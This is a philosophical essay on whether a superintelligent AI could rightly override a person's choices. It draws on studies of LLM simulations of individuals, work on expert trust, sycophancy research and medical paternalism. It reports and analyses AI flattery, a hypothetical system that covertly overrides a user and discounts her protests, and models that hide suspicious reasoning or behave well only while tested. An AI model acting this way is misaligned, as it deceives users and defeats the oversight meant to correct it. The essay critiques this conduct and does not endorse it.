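Language models made it possible to imitate a person's answers to almost any question. Some researchers use this to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would want, but most tests use surveys. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, mainly about their life stories and their views on society. They gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then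 again two weeks later.

According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the simulations in the 2024 study reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. This figure is normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. For example, if a person answering the same questions twice repeats 80% of their answers, and a model matches 68% of them, the model's normalised score is 68 divided by 80, or 85%. The score is adjusted this way because it seems unfair to blame a model for failing to match answers that the person would not repeat.

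A model with a normalised score of 85% can therefore be wrong more than 15% of the time, and in the example it was wrong almost a third of the time. A normalised score also doesn't show how well a model could do without knowing anything about the person. Park and colleagues have since revised the study and run it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and their results allow that comparison. In the table, the survey row gives the percentage of answers that match, and the other two rows give the average error, so lower numbers are better there.

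| What the simulation predicted | Random guess | Same answer for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the General Social Survey (% correct) | 35 | 59.3 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Personality scores (error on a 1–5 scale) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in games for real money (error on a 0–1 scale) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

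On the survey, the best simulation's normalised score is about 92%, but giving every participant the sample's most common answer would score about 75%. The simulation covers roughly two-thirds of the distance from that score to the participants' own consistency. This is still a real gain, and it came from information about the individuals beyond their age, sex, race and similar details, since a model that had only those did hardly better than the common answer.

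Neither interviews nor surveys improved the simulations' predictions in the games, which tested how people share money or cooperate when there is something to lose. No simulation clearly did better than guessing the average choice. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to the ones that would earn the most money, a distortion that Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. Of the three tests, the games come closest to Ana's decision, because her money is at stake too. A model that predicts people will maximise their earnings would not predict that she would give up a good salary for a hut.

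A model's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency. Suppose someone is in two minds about a question and says yes on eight days out of ten. Their answers on two different days will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, which gives a normalised score of 118% (0.8 / 0.68). A superintelligence could therefore predict what Ana will say better than her last answer does, knowing only which way she usually leans.

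### How much of the accuracy is about the individual

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", which are language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the people themselves in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, where 100% would mean matching the person exactly on every scale. A model with no information about the person reached 73.4%, and one with only demographic facts reached 74.6%, which was not statistically different from the full twin. Random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence. Demographic facts alone gave 0.145, so the 500 answers helped a little. An earlier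 test of the same kind of twins had reported a normalised accuracy of 88%.

Ahn and colleagues explain how a model can score well and still have learned little about the person. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. A model that gets the averages right will look accurate because most people don't deviate much. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

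They then tested whether the departures were more than noise. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their departures was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. Some people give higher answers than others on everything, but much more often a person is above average on one topic and below average on another. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own answer from a few weeks earlier recovered 58% of it. Longer descriptions of the person, different prompts and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, left most of it unrecovered. Training two models on human answers made them worse at recovering these individual differences, even though the spread of answers in one model's simulated population became more realistic.

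These findings seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations beat the common answer by a wide margin. The subject matter may explain part of the difference. In Ahn and colleagues' study, the model recovered 13.4 points of the variation in people's support for policies and only 0.4 in everything else, although people were about equally consistent on both. The General Social Survey, which Park and colleagues used, is largely about politics, religion and confidence in institutions. Opinions on these tend to go together, so a model given a few of them can infer others. Whether Ana wants to live on a mountain is more like a taste for coriander than an opinion on taxes, so it may be harder to infer. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, and their participants had talked for two hours about their own lives.

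Other recent tests support the less favorable findings about models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of four language models predicted individuals' answers to the General Social Survey better than a simple lookup by demographic group, which was right 58.9% of the time. On the multi-country World Values Survey, the models were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points worse than the lookup. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models can infer people's personalities from their writing. Many of the models' estimates stayed close to average scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

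Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in Britain give their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments about them. All six language models tested failed to reproduce people's initial views. When the models started from views they had generated themselves, they also failed to reproduce how people changed their minds. Adding demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A system would need to predict how people change their minds to judge whether one more conversation would change Ana's.

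*Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) tested whether a language model trained further on individual people's collections of text could predict which general-knowledge questions those people would answer correctly. It could not do so reliably, and it did worse than a rule that always predicted the more common result. The model answered 81% of the core questions correctly, against 63% for the participants, so it had to imitate less knowledgeable people. Whether soft paternalism justifies intervening depends on what the person knows, as with the man at Mill's damaged bridge, so a system that can't predict this would have to ask.

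### Predicting how satisfied people are

Several groups have tested whether machines can predict life satisfaction, the usual survey measure of how people feel about their lives as a whole. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' predictions, based on the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, with the satisfaction those people reported. The models' average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points on a ten-point scale. Ordinary regression had an error of 1.37, though it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same survey. Still, the gap was as large as 0.43 points, and the researchers note that a shift of about 0.4 is comparable to the effect of losing a job or getting married.

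The models' predictions were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom a benevolent paternalist would presumably most want to help. In the survey data, people who felt they had more freedom were considerably more satisfied, and all four models also underestimated this difference. An AI with the same fault would underestimate how much it harms people to lose control of their own decisions, and so would be too ready to override them.

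In a larger test with newer models, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared six models' predictions of life satisfaction with the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Every model's predictions varied less than people's answers. The typical spread of satisfaction within an income group was 2.17 points in the survey, 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six. The models did reproduce much of the pattern across income groups, with satisfaction varying more among poorer people than among richer ones. The pattern hardly changed when Powdthavee removed income from the profiles he gave Claude Sonnet 5, so that model could reproduce it from other details in the profiles.

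These models are therefore better at describing groups than the individuals in them. Even when given hundreds of facts about someone, they can still predict something close to what is usual for that kind of person. This suggests that having detailed information about Ana would not by itself allow a superintelligence to escape Mill's objection to general presumptions.

A model with high overall accuracy can have the same weakness. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports that one approach reached 93.74% accuracy but a macro F1 score of only 73.21%. Macro F1 is the average of a model's scores for each group. Each score combines the share of the group's members that the model finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. If 90 of 100 people are satisfied, a model that calls everyone satisfied is 90% accurate but finds none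 of the ten who are not. A large gap between accuracy and macro F1 suggests that the model does much worse on the smaller group.

All three studies predict how satisfied people say they are now from other facts about their present lives. Forecasting how someone will feel five years after a choice they have not yet made is harder. Ana's case calls for comparing her own forecast with a machine's by checking both against how she later feels, and none of the studies makes that comparison. The evidence that people forecast badly and the evidence that machines do come from different experiments, so they do not show which is worse.

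### What Ana has that the system lacks

Current scores do not limit how well a superintelligence could predict people. Most of these models worked from a short written profile, while a superintelligence might have years of Ana's messages, purchases and movements, and be much better at drawing conclusions from them. Even the 39% of variation in people's answers that Ahn and colleagues count as noise might be partly predictable. Someone's answer may change because they just argued with a friend, and a system that knew about the argument might predict the change. The scores are more useful for showing where machines are catching up. Giving a model a rich account of the person has considerably improved predictions of social and political attitudes, but not predictions of choices with money at stake or of the tastes that set one person apart from others of the same background.

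Ana still has three things the models in these studies lacked: her present feelings, the parts of her past that nobody recorded, and aims she has never put into words.

Better sensing would probably help a superintelligence most in judging people's present feelings. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) describes a test of twelve language models on short monologues in which people talked about their daily lives under lockdown. The models had to estimate each speaker's scores on Ryff's scales of psychological well-being, which cover things like purpose in life and personal growth but do not measure mood. To follow mood as well, a superintelligence could combine speech with heart rate, sleep and facial expression, and keep a record of earlier days. It might detect before Ana does that she becomes tense every Sunday evening. But researchers use people's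 own reports to train such systems to recognize contentment, just as Riis and colleagues had to ask dialysis patients how they felt. If the system concludes that Ana is miserable and she says that she isn't, there may be no third measurement to show which of them is right.

Sensors installed today can't record what happened thirty years ago. If Ana's wish for a hut goes back to a summer with her grandfather, the system will learn about it only if she tells someone. Interviews can recover some of this history, and even part of an interview can be informative. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the survey predictions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They suspect that further details make little difference once a model has the relevant facts. That may be true for predicting opinions about government, but a shortened interview might leave out the one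 memory that explains why someone wants a hut.

The best source of information about a person in any of these studies was the person. Someone's answer to a question was far better than hundreds of answers to other questions at predicting how their answer to the same question a few weeks later would differ from the average. A superintelligence that could ask Ana would gain much of her advantage, and might use her answers better than she does. But it would have this source only while she answered honestly, and she would have good reason to stop if she found out that it had used what she said about her doubts to have her loan refused.

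Asking Ana would also reveal some aims she has never mentioned because no one raised the subject. Other aims may not exist yet. She may not have decided whether she wants the hut for the solitude or to prove that she can run a business, and she may find out only by living there. If so, no sensor could detect her aim in advance. A system could estimate how likely she is to settle on each answer, but a persuasive one might determine her answer by how it phrased the question.

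## Whether a superintelligence would care, and how anyone could tell

Better prediction undermines the knowledge premise but not the care premise. A system might foresee Ana's next five years in detail and not care how they go, much as a con artist can know his victim very well. If it doesn't aim at her good, its knowledge makes matters worse, because it knows which arguments she finds hard to resist and when she is too tired to argue.

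### Mill's reason for the care premise

In *On Liberty*, Mill says that other people's interest in a person's well-being is "trifling" compared with the person's own, except where there is strong personal attachment, and that society's interest in the individual is "fractional, and altogether indirect". He offers this as an observation about human beings, with little argument. It is plausible because other people have their own lives to run. A bank official who refuses Ana's loan has his own family to think about, and if the refusal turns out badly for her, he will probably never hear of it.

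An AI need not be like this. Its developer could try to make it aim only at Ana's good, and it would have no family or career competing for its attention. Mill's reasoning doesn't rule out such a system. If it existed, it would be a true exception to the care premise, perhaps a purer one than a husband, who has his own wishes about where to live.

Ana has reasons to trust a devoted husband, though, that don't apply to the system. She has seen him go out of his way for her for twenty years, and if he talks her out of the hut he will have to live with her disappointment. The system would not suffer from its mistakes. Its aims would come from training run by a company with millions of customers, so the company's interest in her would be about as fractional as society's.

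A system can also fall short of caring about her without being hostile. It might serve its operator's income. It might pursue something that usually goes along with her good, such as her approval, even when that no longer serves her good. Or it might sincerely aim at her good, but by its own idea of what that is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering that user, "however well-intentioned" the AI is.

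London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, propose a more exact account of what an AI would have to aim at to benefit someone. They start from the person's considered life plan rather than passing desires, and rate each way of living separately against each of the person's goals. One way of living is better than another only if it does better on some goal and worse on none. If Ana wants both security and adventure, the job does better on one and the hut on the other, so neither is better overall, and she has reason to pursue either. A system that added the two ratings into one score would be using weights that Ana never gave it.

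London and Heidari's account also shows how an override could wrong Ana without obviously harming her. Their first condition for permissible treatment is that it leaves a person able to live above a basic minimum in areas such as health and control over their surroundings. Blocking the loan would meet this condition, because she still has her job and her home. But they say that treatment which meets it can still be wrong if it restricts the person's considered life plan. Someone who audited the system by checking only Ana's health and bank balance would therefore find no problem.

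### Judging a better judge

Ana would have to assess a party that knows far more than she does. Plato raises this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He is mainly asking who knows more, but Ana can grant that the system knows more and still need to find out what it wants.

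A novice usually can't check an expert's premises. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point while the other has no reply, she may reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, polished answers can come from coaching. A superintelligence would probably win a debate whichever side it took, so winning would be no evidence about its aims.

Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent of one another, as Goldman shows with probabilities. Suppose an adviser calls a move bad for someone in 90% of the cases where it is bad and 10% of the cases where it isn't. If Ana starts out 50% confident that the move is bad, hearing this should make her 90% confident. A second adviser who is equally reliable and reaches the same view separately raises that to nearly 99%. A second adviser who merely repeats the first would do so whether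 or not the move was bad, so her confidence should stay at 90%. Copies of one AI model are like the adviser who repeats the first. Rival models may be only slightly better if their developers trained them on similar data by similar methods.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. If he is right, a second opinion from a non-independent expert may sometimes be worth something. It would still be a poor test of benevolence, since two copies of a system with bad aims would both vouch for the system.

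Anyone who relies on credentials to judge whether a superintelligence cares must also trust whoever awards them. The examiners would be either people less able than the superintelligence or other AIs whose aims are open to the same doubt.

Evidence of bias is more useful to Ana because she needs no technical knowledge to find out who owns the system and how it earns money. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to notice. If every developer trained its models to win users' approval, comparing models would not reveal the bias.

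Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. An untrained person today can't check a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day can. Ana could likewise compare the system's forecasts of her moods with how she later felt, and a run of successes would show that it forecasts well. But there is no date on which anyone could check its benevolence. A system that wanted control of her affairs later would have good reason to advise her well now, so years of good advice would rule out a clumsy manipulator but not a patient one.

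Goldman concludes that novices are often in a daunting position but are not helpless. A more pessimistic view is that using his tests well already takes some of the expertise the novice lacks.

### When a protest counts as a symptom

Suppose the system blocks the loan, and Ana finds out and objects. Her objection should be among the best evidence that the system has misjudged her, because she is the only source for aims she has never written down or mentioned. But the system may have predicted her objection. According to its model, people set on a regrettable move tend to defend it angrily, so it treats her anger as part of the error it is correcting.

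Whether this is reasonable depends on how often people protest when an override is right and how often they protest when it is wrong. The table shows how confident a system should be that it was right to block the loan after she protests or calmly accepts the decision, if it was 90% confident beforehand.

| How the system reads a protest | Chance of protest if the override is right | Chance of protest if it is wrong | Confidence after a protest | Confidence after calm acceptance |
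|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a sign of its own mistake | 40% | 80% | 82% | 96% |
| As uninformative | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| As a symptom of Ana's error | 80% | 40% | 95% | 75% |

If Ana's protest makes the system more confident, her calm acceptance has to make it less confident. A system that grew more confident either way would not be learning from her reactions, and nothing she did could change its conclusion.

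Reading a protest as a symptom is sometimes correct. People with a drinking problem often deny it, and their denial can be a sign of the problem. But the system's percentages depend on how often people protest when an override is wrong, and to learn that, it needs cases that it has recognised as wrong. If it classes everyone who protests as mistaken, it will never record a protest against a wrong override, and each protest will seem to confirm its model. Once Ana saw that arguing made the system surer that she was confused, she would also have a reason to keep quiet or pretend to agree, and the system would lose what it might have learned from her.

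Something similar has already happened with a chatbot. According to El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a discovery that mattered for world security. Whenever he had doubts, ChatGPT found arguments to sustain the belief, and it explained possible rejection by other people as resistance to a revolutionary idea. The belief began to collapse when he put the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which had taken no part in the conversation. ChatGPT was flattering Brooks, whereas Ana's system would be opposing her, but both treat disagreement as support for their claims. Ana would likewise need an outside judgment, from a person or a separate system that could reverse the decision and hear her objection without first accepting the system's explanation of why she was making it.

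### How confident in its benevolence would anyone need to be?

Suppose someone is deciding whether to let the system block Ana's purchase, and count leaving her alone as 0. If the system is benevolent, blocking gains 1 if she would have regretted the move and loses 1 if she wouldn't have. With a 90% chance of regret, the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the system is not benevolent, blocking costs her an amount L. Let p be the probability that it is benevolent. Blocking beats leaving her alone when

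0.8p > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (0.8 + L).

The value of p must exceed about 0.56 if L is 1 and about 0.93 if L is 10. The next table gives this threshold for other values of L and other forecasts of regret.

| Loss if the system is not benevolent (L) | 60% chance of regret | 90% chance of regret | Certain regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 93% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

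When L is 10, replacing a 90% forecast with certainty lowers the confidence needed in the system's aims only from 93% to 91%. Better prediction does little to make up for doubt about those aims when the possible harm is large.

L is likely to be well above 1. If Ana regrets the hut, she can sell it. A system with bad aims and the power to block loans would not have to stop at one refusal, and if it worked in secret, she would not know to resist it. It might also be making decisions for millions of others and could harm all of them at the same time, whereas an official with bad motives harms the people in his district.

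The model simplifies by treating benevolence as all or nothing, though a system might care about Ana somewhat and about its operator's profits somewhat more. It also gives regret and a missed success equal weight. If the hut would have been the best thing in Ana's life, blocking it might mean a loss of 5 for her, which reduces the expected gain from 0.8 to 0.4. At a loss of 9 the gain disappears, however benevolent the system is. And p should be the probability that the system is benevolent given that it wants to block her loan without telling her, which may be lower than the probability people would have assigned before learning that.

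The model leaves out advice, too. If Ana can ignore bad advice, L is small and she needs little confidence before listening. The model also assigns no value to her making the choice herself. Suppose she loses V whenever the decision is taken from her, whatever happens afterwards. Blocking is worthwhile only when 0.8p > (1 − p)L + V. With L at 1 and V at 0.5, the threshold rises from 56% to 83%. If V is 0.8 or more, no degree of confidence is enough.

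### What today's systems have learned to aim at

Present-day chatbots seldom override people and are more likely to agree with them too readily. This sycophancy bears on the care premise because it shows that a system trained partly on users' reactions can end up pursuing their approval.

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one failure. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot too affirming. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to El País, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system could feed anger, encourage rash actions and reinforce negative emotions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the safeguards against sycophancy. Early tests had looked good, and people who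 tried the new version tended to prefer it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so even the developer, with full access to the model, missed the problem before release.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and report that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, and according to Stanford Report (2026) it combines general requests for advice with posts about disputes on Reddit. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen posts where the community judged the user to be in the wrong, so the human rate there was zero by design.

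The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference to its effect. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the two kinds of reply as about equally objective, so they may not have been able to tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, not what people went on to do, and quarrels with other people are not self-regarding choices. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that Ana could judge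 a system's good faith by talking to it.

People may prefer a less useful adviser to a better one. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary default model. People enjoyed the agreeable one more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

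In the largest study of real use, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the category nearest to Ana's question. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that a user had already done something they would not otherwise have chosen, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers think this is an underestimate, because people who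 regret something may never return to say so.

Users gave the risky conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, including those where they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many had come to regret it. Approval falls when people notice the harm, so training a system on approval does little to discourage harm they don't notice. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the share of answers that took over users' decisions.

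Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate the conversations and checked a sample against human ratings. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of the human ones on a four-step scale. This check is reasonable for a chatbot whose conversations people can understand. It would be much less reassuring for a superintelligence, because the human raters might not recognise subtle manipulation.

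More recent results are mixed. BNT's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (November 2026) reports that researchers in Würzburg put 192 questions to several chatbots. In each question, someone described their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justified it and asked if it was all right. The chatbots objected in about nine cases out of ten, though some agreed in morally grey areas. The models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer. BNT adds that Google's newest Gemini model still scores below what the company considers well balanced in its own tests.

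A caring manner is weak evidence of care. El Día's *Algunas inteligencias artificiales cometen errores para satisfacer al usuario* reports research in which training five models to sound warmer and more empathetic could raise their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Developers also have evidence that users never see. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception. That works only if the written reasoning is what produced the answer. A model penalized in training for suspicious-looking reasoning might learn to make its reasoning look innocent.

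### Could verification improve?

Optimists can point out that people have ways of testing an AI that they don't have for one another. Ana can't make a thousand copies of her husband and tempt each one differently, but a developer can do this with a model. Researchers can also look inside the model. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study presented in October 2026, in which four researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, agreeing in order to please, and agreeing with good reason. They could strengthen or weaken each tendency without much effect on the other two. If researchers could separate caring about someone from merely appearing to care in the same way, Ana would no longer have to rely on the system's behaviour to tell whether it cared.

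Simple fixes sometimes work too. According to Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology published a study in September 2026 on making chatbots less likely to confirm delusional beliefs. In their simulations, Lee reports, a single instruction not to simply agree cut such replies by 73.8%. But El Día describes research that traced sycophancy to how models represent a question internally, which suggests that asking a model to be objective may not be enough. The models in that research deferred more often to opinions phrased in the first person, so Ana might get a franker answer by asking about a friend who wants to buy a hut.

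These methods depend on someone knowing the right answer. Researchers can tell well-founded agreement from agreement meant to please because they can check which answers are correct. Nobody can check Ana's decision that way, and researchers may have no confirmed examples of real and feigned benevolence in a superintelligence to learn from. Staged temptations have a related weakness, because a system much cleverer than its testers might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

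Still, Ana would not need to become an expert to benefit from better verification. If engineers developed a reliable test, she could rely on their report, as she relies on engineers when she crosses a bridge. Goldman's questions would then apply to the engineers, and she could answer more of them than she could about the superintelligence, because she can find out who pays the engineers and whether systems they approved later turned out to be unsafe.

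## What medicine shows about deferring to experts

Someone who relies on an engineer's report is deferring, which means accepting another's judgment because the other is better placed to judge. Doctors are the experts people most often defer to about their own lives. A patient with an irregular heartbeat usually can't read the trace of her own heart and has never seen the drug trials, but she takes the tablets. The case for deferring to a superintelligence extends this habit:

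1. People reasonably defer to doctors, because doctors know far more than they do about illness and treatment.
2. A superintelligence would know far more than any doctor, and would know about careers, money and friendship as well as illness.
3. People should therefore defer to a superintelligence even more readily, and on more subjects.

This is a good argument for listening to advice, but not for overriding a person's choice, because a patient who defers to a doctor still decides to take the tablets and can stop at any time. To support blocking Ana's loan, the analogy would need cases in which doctors are right to treat competent patients against their will.

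The introduction to a 2004 issue of Virtual Mentor, the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes the older doctors then training students as coming from a time when paternalism was the norm in good practice. The profession has since largely given up paternalism, and only some of the reasons concern how much doctors know.

### What makes trust in a doctor reasonable

A patient and her doctor usually want the same thing. Someone who arrives at a clinic with a broken wrist wants it to heal, and the doctor can tell from her complaint what to treat and what to leave alone. Ana could have the same relationship with a superintelligence if she asked whether the hut's roof would bear a metre of snow. But if the system advises her on how to live, there is no complaint to set the goal, so it has to decide what counts as her life going well. Hedonists, desire theorists and believers in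 objective lists disagree about that.

Doctors also have a track record that patients can rely on without checking it themselves. Researchers compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not, and they could test a superintelligence's advice the same way, by giving it to half of a group of volunteers. But a heart trial can count deaths, while a trial of advice about how to live needs a measure of how well a life is going, and people disagree about that measure. Even in medicine, a good record with treatments does not guarantee that doctors get patients' wishes right. A 2026 review, *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, cites a study in which the care that patients said they wanted matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

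Other experts can check a doctor's work. A patient can ask for a second opinion, a court can award damages, and a licensing board can stop a negligent doctor from practising. These checks depend on other doctors being able to follow the first doctor's reasoning. Perhaps only another AI could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, and that AI might have the same faults. People could still withdraw the system from use, as a board strikes off a doctor, but only while banks and hospitals could still manage without it.

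Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, patients may also refuse any treatment that a doctor recommends. This right matters more than the other safeguards because it limits the damage when they fail. A patient who suspects that a drug company has influenced her doctor can choose not to take the tablets. Ana has the same protection only if she can ignore the superintelligence as easily.

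The medical analogy allows a superintelligence to refuse help as well as give advice. LSU Law's *Paternalism in Medicine* explains that doctors must do what is medically best and should never provide improper care merely because a patient asks for it. So patients have a right to refuse treatment but not to demand it. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that thought the hut a mistake might decline to write Ana's business plan. Making the bank turn her down is more like a doctor calling every other clinic in town to make sure nobody treats a patient. If every bank used the same system, the difference would shrink, because the system's refusal to help would have almost the same effect as a ban.

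### The arguments against the paternalist doctor

Doctors in the older tradition more often withheld the truth from patients than forced treatment on them. Ben-Moshe credits the philosopher Allen Buchanan with extending the idea of paternalism to include interference with a person's information as well as their actions.

Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, examines the main justification doctors gave for withholding bad news, which was that they have a duty to prevent or minimise harm to the patient and certain news would do the patient great harm. Buchanan objects that this justifies withholding the news only if telling the patient would do more harm, on balance, than keeping quiet. To know that, the doctor would have to compare the patient's whole future with and without the news, including what she would do with her last months if she knew they were her last. Few doctors know a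 patient well enough to make that comparison.

Buchanan considers two other defences of withholding information. One is that patients tacitly authorise their doctors to do whatever minimises harm. He replies that most patients have agreed to nothing so broad. The other is that patients can't understand the information. Buchanan thinks this confuses medical science, which patients may not understand, with the risks and benefits they need to know about, which they usually can understand.

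Greater knowledge might let a superintelligence overcome the objection about comparing futures, but not the objection about authorisation, because Ana has not agreed to let anyone minimise her regrets by any available means.

Another philosopher, Alan Goldman (not the Alvin Goldman who wrote *Experts*), attacked medical paternalism in *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980). Course notes from Stanford University set out the argument he wanted to refute:

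- Telling a patient the truth may depress her or lead her to choose a worse treatment, and so may damage her health.
- People who consult doctors presumably care about health and long life.
- Damage to her health, or an earlier death, would therefore go against the patient's own true ranking of what matters.
- So a doctor may sometimes override her right to the information.

This argument is harder to dismiss because it appeals to the patient's values, not the doctor's. Goldman rejects its assumption that patients care most about health and long life. He argues that few people put these above everything else, and that societies don't either, since they fight wars and spend money on many things besides medicine. He concludes that self-determination is a more fundamental value than health or long life.

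Recent evidence supports him on the ranking. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (2026) reports the priorities of 218 patients. Only 37.2% chose prolonging life, while 88.1% chose independence in daily activities and 75.2% chose not being a burden to others. A doctor who assumed these women cared most about living longer would have been wrong about the majority of them.

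A system that knew Ana's own ranking would not need to assume anything about what people in general want. But if Goldman is right about self-determination, most people strongly want to make their own decisions. If a benevolent system learned that Ana does, it would have a reason to leave the decision about the hut to her. It would find a different preference in a patient who says "you decide, doctor" and means it.

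In the early 1970s, the American medical ethicist Robert Veatch identified a more general mistake, the "generalization of expertise," in which people assume that someone with technical expertise in a subject is also an expert on the value judgments that arise in it. An oncologist may know that a drug adds three months of life on average and causes severe nausea, but whether those months are worth having is a value judgment outside oncology. Veatch compared doctors who made that judgment for their patients to priests, and Emanuel and Emanuel, in their 1992 article on models of the doctor–patient relationship, note that the paternalistic model is also called "priestly."

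Surveys of American doctors suggest that their value judgments were unreliable. When Donald Oken questioned doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey that Dennis Novack and colleagues published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Better cancer treatments may account for part of the change, but nobody had discovered that patients' interests were the opposite of what doctors had thought. Each generation had treated its own opinion about what patients could bear as professional knowledge.

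Veatch's argument shows that being an expert on treatment does not make someone an expert on values, but it does not show that nobody could be both. There are also two sorts of expertise about values. One is knowing what Ana cares about, which is a fact about her that a system could learn and show it had learned. The other is knowing what is worth caring about, and predicting people well does not qualify a system to judge that.

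### A patient who refuses blood

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that God forbids them to accept blood, and many refuse a transfusion even when they expect to die without one. Suppose a surgeon tells a Witness that she will probably bleed to death without a transfusion. She understands, believes him and refuses. They agree about the medicine, so a more accurate estimate of her chances would give her no reason to change her mind.

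Ben-Moshe considers the doctor clearly paternalistic if he gives the blood anyway, during the operation, on the grounds that society regards the patient's religious beliefs as mistaken. That standard comes entirely from outside the patient's own values, whereas in Ben-Moshe's other example an injured man acts against values he has long held.

In a similar case in Ontario in 1979, a doctor gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car accident, although a nurse had found a card in her purse saying that she was a Witness and refused blood. The transfusions may well have saved her life. She sued and won $20,000 in damages even though the doctor's medical judgment was probably sound, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990.

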